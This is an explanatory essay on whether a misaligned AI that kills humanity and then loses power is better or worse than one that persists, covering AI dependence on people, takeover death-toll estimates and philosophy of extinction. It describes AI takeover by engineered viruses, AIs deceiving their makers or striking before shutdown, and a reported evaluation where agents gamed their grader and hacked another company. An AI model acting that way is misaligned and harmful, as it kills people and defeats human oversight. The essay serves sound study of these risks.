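# When a misaligned AI destroys humanity and then fails itself: how to value the outcome

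## How an AI could destroy humanity and then fail itself

Hundreds of scientists, AI developers and public figures have warned that artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction. Much of the debate concerns misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject. An AI that destroyed humanity might not last long itself, because AI systems depend on electricity, chips and buildings that people maintain. In the usual scenario, though, the machines carry on after people die or lose control.

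Suppose a misaligned AI helps to release several engineered viruses in the same month, and nearly everyone is dead by the end of the season. The AI is still running in its data centres. Then coal stops arriving at the power stations, a fault takes out one region of the grid, and no crew comes to reset it. The data centres switch to backup generators. When the diesel runs out, the AI stops, and nobody is left who could restart it.

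To judge how bad this outcome is, it is natural to compare it with one in which the AI keeps running. Joint collapse means that humanity is dead or permanently crippled and the AI that caused this has also stopped running. AI succession means that a misaligned AI takes over and persists, with or without surviving humans. Each outcome has two versions.

| Outcome | People | The AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
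| Joint collapse, everyone dead | None left | Stopped |
| Joint collapse, crippled survivors | Scattered groups who cannot rebuild what they had | Stopped |
| AI succession without humans | None left | Running and maintaining itself |
| AI succession with humans | Alive but disempowered | Running and in control |

Disempowerment here means that humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. Because this differs from death, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and permanent disempowerment separately. A joint collapse in which everyone dies is also a final extinction, meaning that the human species ends and leaves no successor.

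The outcome is joint collapse whether the AI stops a few hours or twenty years after destroying humanity. An AI that ran for a hundred thousand years before stopping would be hard to classify, since most of what might be good or bad about AI succession could have happened by then.

### What keeps an AI running

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone in a society like the present one would probably doom itself as well.

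Electricity is the most urgent need. Data centres draw on an outside grid, and people run the power stations that feed it. Those stations have many parts that break, and people work at many stages of making the replacements. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), a paper about how human survivors might cope after a catastrophe, reports that most plants need regular replacement of key equipment and that there is little precedent for running one without modern supply chains. Some US military bases, cut off from the grid in drills or natural disasters, needed more than a week to get their backup generators going. A nuclear reactor at an Arctic base broke down almost continuously until its operators retired it early. This evidence comes from what the paper calls a very shallow review, but the crews in these examples had problems even with working hands, training and a functioning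 country to support them.

The AI would also need to replace its chips. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step and the steps scattered across the world. Much of the knowledge has never been written down. Engineers pass it on by apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. In an interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

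Many copies of an AI may run on the same model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same infrastructure, so a single failure can hit many copies at once. Lo and Zhao (2026) point this out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, and add that people do much of the work of restoring the copies. If an AI had killed those people, the first such failure would be permanent.

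It is easy to overestimate how far automation has reduced this dependence on people. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that removing all the people would still cut output by 100% in every major sector of the economy. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but it would sit idle in the fields without anyone to operate it. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the machines in a sector can first keep operating by themselves, however badly.

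AI Impacts considers several objections to its own argument. One is that a very capable AI might work out the whole supply chain alone. AI Impacts replies that the AI would not know it had succeeded until it tried, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would not guarantee these skills, since most people have fully capable hands and still find a trade hard to learn. Another objection is that the AI could practise beforehand. It could, but people would have a better chance of noticing an AI that makes semiconductors or maintains its own grid than one that lies about its aims. The AI might also coerce or persuade the people who have the skills until it has acquired them too. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, but replies that these people are numerous and spread over the globe, which makes them harder to win over than a hand-picked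 few.

A remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone, but adds that murder-suicide happens among humans and is still a problem to consider.

One reader of the post complained that AI Impacts overlooked obvious partial remedies because it never tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems. The premise is also questionable, because an AI that could plan to kill eight billion people in one second would probably have planned for its own power supply. The argument seems to fit weaker systems better, ones strong enough to do terrible harm but too limited or careless to survive it.

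### Why it might happen anyway

A careful AI with long-term goals would have reason to wait. But waiting is also risky, since every month gives people another chance to find the AI and shut it down, or to build a rival with different aims. An AI might strike early because it judged that risk to be worse than the risk of the power grid failing, and then fail when the grid does. It might also be wrong about what it can do, which is quite likely if it has had to avoid practising where people could see.

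An AI could also destroy humanity and then fail because its aims are short-sighted. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers cases in which people have less and less hold over a superintelligent AI. In the bleakest case, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI whose aims end next week has no special reason to spare the electricians who keep it running. A 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, recounted by Lo and Zhao, is a mild real example of narrow aims causing wide damage. Roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into working out how their grading system operated, deceiving it or interfering with it. About 700 joined in hacking the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the incident was very far from a global catastrophe.

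Humanity could also be destroyed without any single AI system deciding to do it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a world in which states let drone fleets with hard-coded red lines defend their borders. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchanges escalate into a war that kills almost everyone. No machine in this scenario weighs its own survival against the deaths of the people it depends on. Whether the drones outlast their makers would depend on how much of the industry that supports them can run without workers.

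Finally, an AI may be indifferent to its own end because someone built it that way. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes AI that does not value its own continuation, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The proposal is meant to make AI safer, and it may, because an AI with nothing to protect has less reason to deceive its makers. But the AI Impacts argument relies on the AI wanting to survive, and an AI without that desire would not spare people just because it needed them to survive.

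### When an AI could do without people

Whether a catastrophe ends in joint collapse or in AI succession depends largely on the order of events. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the AI systems that already govern the world build a large fleet of robots and a self-contained economy before they start to harvest the biosphere, including people, for building materials and fuel. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI can kill everybody and itself without robots, but it needs infrastructure that works without humans if it is to rule a world after they are gone.

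*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) gives the most useful definition of that condition. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain it, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need swarms of robots to repair the power system and buildings. To grow, they could at first run more copies on existing hardware by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to cope with scarce materials, their own pollution and geomagnetic storms.

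Whether an AI could survive without people depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots, in a world where people still run the plants themselves. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build the robots in time, though she says it might find a creative solution. An AI in that position is a good candidate for joint collapse.

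In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In the interview, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come from watching robots. Six years before the interview, he reported on Starship, a company whose small delivery robots travel on pavements at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though as far as he can tell they needed no major breakthrough. He thinks self-sufficiency would require robots with something close to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. They would also have to be cheap and run for years without returning to the factory. Even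 starting from a good prototype, he expects it would take ten to twenty years before there are hundreds of millions of them.

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor, and software is improving fast. She expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel. Firms have a strong financial motive to train AI on the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers, and a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She also considers it possible that an AI could do without robots by using tiny self-replicating machines modelled on biology. Lee does not rule that out, but thinks it might take decades.

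Cotra and Lee also disagree about how few people an AI would need. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people, each with a camera and an earpiece, who do whatever the AI tells them, while millions of robots do the rest. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought the number would be more like tens of millions. Robots may do 99% of a task and still need a person on site for the last 1%, so if the economy needs a mine in Chile, someone must be there. Cotra's guess for the present is also tens of millions, so the two differ over how far and how fast the number could fall. Nobody seems to have done the detailed count of people, machines and power plants that she would like to see.

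The number of human helpers an AI needs affects which outcome follows. An AI that needs a thousand could kill nearly everyone else, keep those thousand and persist, which would be AI succession with humans. This would not work for an AI that needs forty million. A plague with a 99% death rate would leave about eighty million people alive, but they would not be enough because they would be scattered, grieving, short of food and mostly far from where the AI needed them.

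The forecasts also matter because joint collapse can happen only while an AI is able to destroy humanity but unable to survive without it. This period may be short if Cotra is right, but could last for decades if Lee is right. In Lo and Zhao's model, which bears on this period, human and AI populations affect each other's growth. When AI cannot restore itself after shared failures, a shrinking human population weakens the AI too. The AI's harmful influence then fades, and under the model's assumptions human numbers never fall to zero. That protection can disappear as AI becomes more autonomous. It also works only against gradual harm, because the feedback would not have time to stop a virus that kills within weeks.

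### Rebuilding from what people leave behind

Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is hard to achieve, and an AI might survive with much less if it could rely on salvage for long enough. People who have thought about the question disagree most sharply on this point.

Suppose that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as able as a brilliant human, running on a solar-powered chip, with two remotely operated robots. Those who expect the AI to recover point to the equipment that people would leave behind. Solar panels work for thirty years. Chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust, and there would be hundreds of millions of them in homes and data centres. The AI could run more copies of itself as the robots brought back chips and panels, and the robots could add to the workforce by assembling crude robots from car parts. The AI could put off making new chips, then use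 electron-beam lithography, which is slow but needs much simpler machines than those in today's leading factories. Because it would have no competitors, the AI could tolerate slow production that would ruin a company.

Sceptics argue that the power grid would fail within days without staff, and that an AI in large data centres would lose power within two weeks. They also argue that a clumsy robot building another from scrap would produce an even clumsier one and wear itself out in the process. Some think that even an AI with ten thousand existing robots would struggle to last more than a few years. Others estimate that it would take 300 to 3,000 years or more before an AI could produce robots sustainably.

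To some extent the two sides have different AIs in mind. An AI that runs on rooftop solar power does not need the grid, and at least one sceptic, once this was clear, conceded that it could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. The question is then how much computing power a capable AI needs. If one chip can support a mind of human level, a single street has enough hardware to begin with. But if steering one robot takes ten thousand chips, the AI needs a data centre, and the power problem returns. Even then, the two-week figure is open to challenge. Stored fuel would last longer because almost all other demand for electricity would have ended when people died, and some data centres may have their own power plants, although these would still need spare parts.

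Wear matters as much as computing. For the robot population to grow, each robot has to build, on average, more than one working replacement before it breaks down for good. Two robots that double their number every year become about a million after nineteen years, well within the life of a solar panel. If the average is below one, the population eventually shrinks to zero, however many chips remain in warehouses. No one seems to have measured this average for robots that work from scrap without human help, which is a reason for caution about confident claims on either side.

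An AI confined to large data centres, in a world with few capable robots, would probably stop running soon after the people who maintained it died. The claim that killing everyone would be suicide is much weaker for a compact AI with robots in many places.

### What the comparison turns on

Which outcome is worse depends partly on how much people lose, which may differ between the two. Joint collapse may leave scattered survivors who are free of the AI but can never rebuild what they had. (If they did eventually recover, the catastrophe would not have been a joint collapse, though nobody could be sure of that at the time.) AI succession may leave people alive under a power they cannot remove. Views also differ on whether the harm of extinction consists only in the deaths and suffering of those who go through it, or also in the loss of the lives and achievements that would have followed. On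 the first view, it might make little difference whether the machines stop.

On most other views, the value of the outcome depends heavily on what happens afterwards. If the AI stops, it leaves an Earth with forests, oceans and wild animals but no one to build or plan anything, and the value of that world could be positive, zero or negative. If the AI survives, the future may be vast. Its value depends on whether the AI is a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, or creates others who are, and on whether those beings' lives go well. An AI with no feelings could still cause a great deal of suffering in creatures that have them. If the AI was a moral patient, its end might be a further loss in joint collapse.

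After the AI fails, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilization from elsewhere might arrive. The resources left for them would depend on whether the AI had already taken the reachable resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to and use. An AI that failed in its first winter would have left nearly all of them untouched.

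## Views that count only the loss of humanity

Some ethical views support the intuition that, if everyone is dead in both outcomes, it doesn't matter whether the machines are still running. Others appear to support it, but only until we specify exactly what they count as the loss.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) uses an example to sort these views. In the example, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) kills everyone on Earth within a week, by means that nobody understands, and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. Torres doubts that this will happen, but the example helps show why people who agree that it would be terrible can disagree about the reason.

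### Three positions on extinction

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, a person can fear the pain of dying without minding the thought of no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. They disagree about whether being extinct makes things worse, better or neither.

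On the equivalence view, human extinction is bad only in so far as the way it happens is bad. If people everywhere freely chose to have no children and the species slowly died out, nothing bad would have happened. If an AI killed everyone, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because no other could kill as many people. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and thinks it gives very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. People underrate those reasons because they have little feel for large numbers. An increase from 1,984,723 deaths to 1,984,724 hardly registers, although it means one more person killed, just as an increase from three to four does.

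On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because it prevents what would have come afterwards, which most often means future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a constant population, with lives of 100 years, about 500 trillion more people would live on Earth. Anyone who counts their missing happiness as a loss will probably think it far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. This loss would be just as large if nobody died violently. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

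Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better than one with them. Some think existence is a harm in itself. Others point to the actual amount of poverty, violence and disease, or to what humans do to other species. Most still condemn mass killing, so they would think it terrible for a superintelligence to kill everyone, even though they would consider the world better afterward. If it instead persuaded everyone to stop having children, they would call the result very good.

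### Whether the AI counts as a successor

Suppose the same virus kills everyone over the same few weeks in two outcomes, and afterwards the AI stops in one and carries on in the other. On the equivalence view the two extinctions are equally bad, because the outcomes differ only after the last person has died. This verdict covers only human extinction, so someone who accepts it may also think that pain in a machine is bad, and would then have a separate reason to care what the AI does next.

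Further-loss views give no single answer because they disagree about whether a successor could make up for the loss. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently, whether or not it leaves a successor, from final extinction, in which it leaves none. If everyone dies, joint collapse and AI succession are both terminal extinctions, but AI succession is a final extinction only if the AI does not count as a successor.

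Some well-known definitions of humanity would include an AI successor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. On that definition, humanity goes extinct in a joint collapse but not in an AI succession, where intelligent life from Earth still exists. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the far future, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. An AI would have to meet both conditions, and one with the required moral status might still not be a descendant in their sense if its only connection to people is that they built it.

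Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen but rank joint collapse and AI succession in opposite orders. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that the different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers on what "humanity" means. A definition cannot settle the comparison anyway, because calling the AI human does not make its future better. It is more useful to ask, for each loss, whether a persisting AI could prevent it.

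| What extinction would take away | If the AI stops | If the AI persists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happy human lives still to come | Lost | Lost |
| Human friendship, singing and jokes | Lost | Lost |
| A complete scientific theory of the universe | Never finished | The AI might finish it |
| Works of art | Decay in abandoned museums | The AI might preserve them or use them as raw material |
| Memory of people who have died | No one left to remember them | The AI may keep records of them |
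| Beings who can act for moral reasons | None known | Perhaps the AI |

All of these losses appear in Torres's survey of further-loss views. The losses in the first two rows are the same in both outcomes if the value lies in human lives and activities. On the total view, the value lies in welfare, whoever has it, so an AI that was a moral patient could replace some of the lost lives.

The other rows are harder to judge. People who regret that humanity would leave its science unfinished may want the science to be finished by anyone, or may want humanity to finish it. An AI could satisfy only the first wish. No one can complete other unfinished business, such as world peace or the brotherhood of man, for people who are dead. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because it would then be as though they had never lived.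 An AI trained on human writing would hold a lot of information about past people, but Anders probably would not have called this remembering them.

Pro-extinctionists would also see humanity gone in both outcomes, so their preference between the two would depend on why they want extinction. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann hoped that science would eventually find a way to end all life in the universe. An AI that had feelings and spread through space would be close to the opposite of what he wanted. People who want humans gone for the sake of forests and animals would also prefer joint collapse if the persisting AI would build over the land. They would have no reason to prefer either outcome if the AI felt nothing and left the rest of nature alone.

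### Worse for whom?

The usual argument for the equivalence view starts from the person-affecting principle that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The catastrophe is worse for everyone it kills. Once they are dead, nobody is left for whom the absence of humanity could be bad, and the people who would have been born later will never exist to miss anything. So if the principle is right, being extinct is not worse than humanity surviving.

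The philosopher Jan Narveson reached a similar conclusion as a utilitarian. He held that it would not be bad if people chose not to have children, even if the species ended as a result, and that nobody has a duty to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns reached it from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject. In her view, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now. A massacre by an AI would be wrong on this view, but only because of what it did to its victims.

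When all humans are dead, the person-affecting argument produces a tie only if no nonhuman beings are affected. If the AI was a moral patient and its life was going well, losing power could be worse for it, and joint collapse would then have at least one more victim. Wild animals alive at the time of the catastrophe could also do worse under an AI that destroyed their habitats.

The argument gives AI succession no credit for happy machines that the AI would create later, because if the AI stops, they never exist and their absence harms no one. On a strict reading, creating miserable machines is not worse for them, because they would otherwise not have existed and so could not have been better off. Many people with person-affecting sympathies find that hard to believe and make an exception for lives full of suffering. With this exception, the beings an AI creates can make AI succession worse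 than joint collapse but never better.

The principle has a more general problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit pressed in the 1980s. A policy that ruins the climate for the next century also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people born into the ruined climate cannot say that another policy would have been better for them, since they would not have existed under it. Most people still think the policy made things worse. Anyone who agrees must reject or weaken the principle, and the argument for ignoring everything after the last death then needs other support.

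### The value of humanity itself

Someone who rejects the person-affecting argument might still think that the AI's fate hardly matters, because the real loss is humanity. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for the welfare of the people in it. Similarly, one might think that the extinction of an animal species is a loss beyond the deaths of its last few members.

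If "humanity" means the biological species, this view, like the equivalence view, ranks the two outcomes equal when everyone is dead. Unlike the equivalence view, it counts a large loss in both outcomes on top of the deaths, and it ranks both much worse than a plague that spares a few million people who can start again. The two outcomes could differ in value if final value belonged to something a machine might inherit, such as reason or culture. Even then, someone who would accept a carefully designed machine as humanity's heir could object to this one because it killed everyone in pursuit of aims its makers would reject.

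Not everyone accepts that humanity has final value, meaning value in itself. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views on which this value is part of the reason to prevent extinction. Humanity will end at some point, and Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when. If he is right, those who believe humanity has final value need to explain why a longer human history would contain more of it.

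Lenman does think that people have good personal reasons to care. They want successors who will think about them and their work after they die, just as many want children to whom they can leave something they value. An AI seems unlikely to satisfy that wish. A novelist who hoped for readers in the next century, for example, would probably take little comfort in an AI storing her books after it had killed everyone.

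### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit tested how much weight people give to the further loss by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. He asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

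Suppose that every death is equally bad. Let D be the badness of everyone dying and L the further loss. The difference between peace and the 99% war is 0.99D. The difference between that war and the one that kills everyone is 0.01D + L, which is greater only if L is more than 0.98D. Parfit's answer therefore requires the further loss to be at least about as bad as everyone alive dying. This requirement is easily met if L includes Sagan's 500 trillion missing lives, but not on the equivalence view, where L is zero.

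A fourth possible outcome is a war that kills everyone but leaves an AI running. On the equivalence view, this is as bad as the third outcome, the war that kills everyone and leaves nothing. The same is true for someone who believes in a further loss but thinks that only humans could have prevented it. For others, the fourth outcome could be much better or much worse than the third, depending on how the AI's future goes.

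Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to members of the public. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and did not specify the catastrophe. They also lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, about 83% of the British control group, then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

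Besides the control group, four groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

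| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British public sample had 1,251 people, the US one 855, the student one 196 and the last group 71. In the three larger samples, every increase over the control group was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it. They add that the first answers may not be people's considered views. They also found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction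 uniquely bad.

The control groups' answers do not show that about four in five people hold the equivalence view. In this version, the difference between 80% and 100% is greater only if L is more than 0.6D. A participant who thought the further loss was half as bad as everybody's death would therefore have chosen the other difference, even though they believed in a further loss. The long-term reminder is also not neutral, since it mentions the lost future but not the suffering of those who die.

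None of the versions included a successor. In the version with a very good future, participants read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. That describes joint collapse reasonably well but might not be true of AI succession, so the results cannot show whether people would think a successor AI made up for part of the loss.

More recent surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give some evidence of people's reasons, though they asked about extinction in general. In two US samples, 69% and 66% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, as did 70% in China. Between 21% and 27% in each sample called it neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% called it good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress,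 the failure of a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. An AI that preserved human knowledge might save some of the progress, but it would not fulfil the duty to future generations or prevent the pain of those who die.

Coleman and colleagues also found that people thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one but tended to call both bad. This is only weak evidence against pure equivalence views, because a painless extinction can still kill people prematurely.

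### How people die, and how many

The deaths have so far been assumed to be the same in both outcomes, but in practice they would probably differ. On the equivalence view, only this difference could make one outcome better or worse than the other.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of all living people, with about a 25% chance that everyone would die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

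Much of the danger in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AIs that did not care about people might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials, and people would die as a by-product. But keeping people alive, in shelters if necessary, would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would use less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to keep people alive could be enough. The AI might have such a motive because of its own values, or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, would reward it for keeping people alive. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

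He gives expansion a 15% chance of causing extinction. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for deaths during the takeover itself, which brings the total to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

Several readers thought this too optimistic. One pointed out that a billionth of the reachable resources could be a galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer that people live and still always find a better use for the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian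 people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt became less optimistic after further thought. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%.

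In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone. He thinks people would fight back before the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

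Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. This is consistent with his other numbers if takeovers make up the first two cases and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 is about 0.89.

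These estimates assume that the AI wins and keeps its power, so they apply to AI succession. With eight billion people alive, Greenblatt's original estimate implies about four billion deaths and Levin's about seven billion. On the equivalence view, a joint collapse that kills everyone is therefore worse than the average AI succession by about four billion deaths on Greenblatt's estimate and about one billion on Levin's, unless the survivors' lives under the AI are bad enough to cancel the difference. Greenblatt already counts some fates as deaths, such as an AI rewiring people's brains so that they approve of it.

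The AIs most likely to fail may also be the most dangerous at the start. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would have more trouble winning otherwise, and he notes that failed attempts could also kill many. One reader argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would want to release a virus as soon as it had enough robots, since people could still launch missiles or build a rival AI. Greenblatt answered that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might do better by gaining power slowly than by provoking a response. Others objected that people who stage coups usually want a population to rule, which an AI would not need.

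Levin adds that a misaligned AI might not act rationally. He says that when current systems defy people, they have often lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. He imagines an AI so disturbed by the result of a physics experiment that it sets out to kill everyone at great risk to itself. An AI like that could easily bring about joint collapse, and it would not hold back just because sparing people required little sacrifice. The sacrifice is small only compared with a vast future, which an AI about to lose its power supply does not have.

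Failure can also save lives, because an AI that stops in its first winter won't go on to boil the oceans. Suppose its viruses kill 95% of people. The remaining 400 million face hunger and disease, and their civilization may be permanently crippled, but the AI no longer threatens them. If it kept running and cared nothing for them, its factories might kill them all within a few decades, though an AI that cared slightly might give them food and shelter they couldn't provide for themselves.

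The manner of death could also differ. Torres argues that dying out may involve a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because people in a disaster often comfort each other with the thought that it is not the end of the world, and in an extinction they might know that it is. A capable AI could kill everyone before they understood what was happening. A clumsy one might leave scattered people to die over several years without medicine or electricity. The last of them might despair at their loneliness, like the narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, who outlives everyone else. If everyone died in both cases, the equivalence view would rank the clumsy AI's catastrophe as worse because of those last years, not because the AI had stopped.

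## What a world without people or machines is worth

Many philosophers would assign a value of zero to a world where both humanity and the AI are gone. That number is easy to misread, and it leaves out the surviving animals.

### Why many views start from zero

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, place it in a wider family of additive views, on which each thing that has value contributes independently to the total. If a world contains nobody who can be well or badly off, there is no welfare to add up, so its value on the total view is zero.

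This zero covers only what happens after the last death. Suppose the catastrophe scores −10 for what it does to its victims, and later generations would have had lives worth 1,000 in total. The empty future adds 0, so the total is −10, which is 1,010 worse than if humanity had survived. If later generations would instead have added −1,000, because they tormented animals or one another, the same total would be 990 better than survival. In both cases, zero is a baseline for comparison, so it doesn't imply that losing everyone makes no difference.

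Other views value an empty world differently. If only suffering counts, an empty world scores zero, the highest possible score, because it contains no suffering. The average view ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone in them. An empty world has no score on this view, because an average over nobody is undefined. But if the average covers everyone in history, an empty future leaves it unchanged after the last person dies.

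*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) classes both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value futures". This grouping is adequate for the paper's purpose, which is to compare avoiding such futures with making good futures better. But it is too coarse for comparing joint collapse with AI succession, because a future can be worth close to zero compared with the best that a civilization could do with many galaxies and still contain more happiness or misery than all of history so far.

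An AI's future could also be worth exactly zero on the total view. *unpicking extinction*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites Bostrom's idea of an "uninhabited society" that has advanced technology and builds complex structures but contains no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters. The essay criticizes Bostrom for not explaining what would be bad about such a society, or for whom. If only welfare counts, the society has the same value as bare rock.

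### Moore's two worlds

Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good without some connection to a mind. In his view, nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature, such as that of a mountain, if no human being could ever contemplate it.

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) replies that he does think it rational. He asks us to imagine a world with mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, all in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. Nobody will ever live in either world or see it. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He accepts that in any real choice some effect on conscious beings would matter more. But he needs only one imaginary case, because Sidgwick's principle allows no exceptions.

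Moore's two worlds, one beautiful and one filthy, are fairly close to two of the outcomes compared here. A joint collapse might leave forests and reefs, while an AI that felt nothing might leave slag heaps, and nobody would ever admire or deplore either. Anyone who shares Moore's intuition that the beautiful world is better has some reason to prefer the joint collapse. But the example only ranks the two worlds. The beautiful one might be better because it is good, or it might be worth nothing and be better only because the filthy one is bad.

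It is also doubtful whether anyone can follow Moore's instructions. A reader has to picture the worlds to compare them, and the disgust at the heap of filth is what an imaginary visitor would feel. The resulting intuition may really be about what it would be like to be there.

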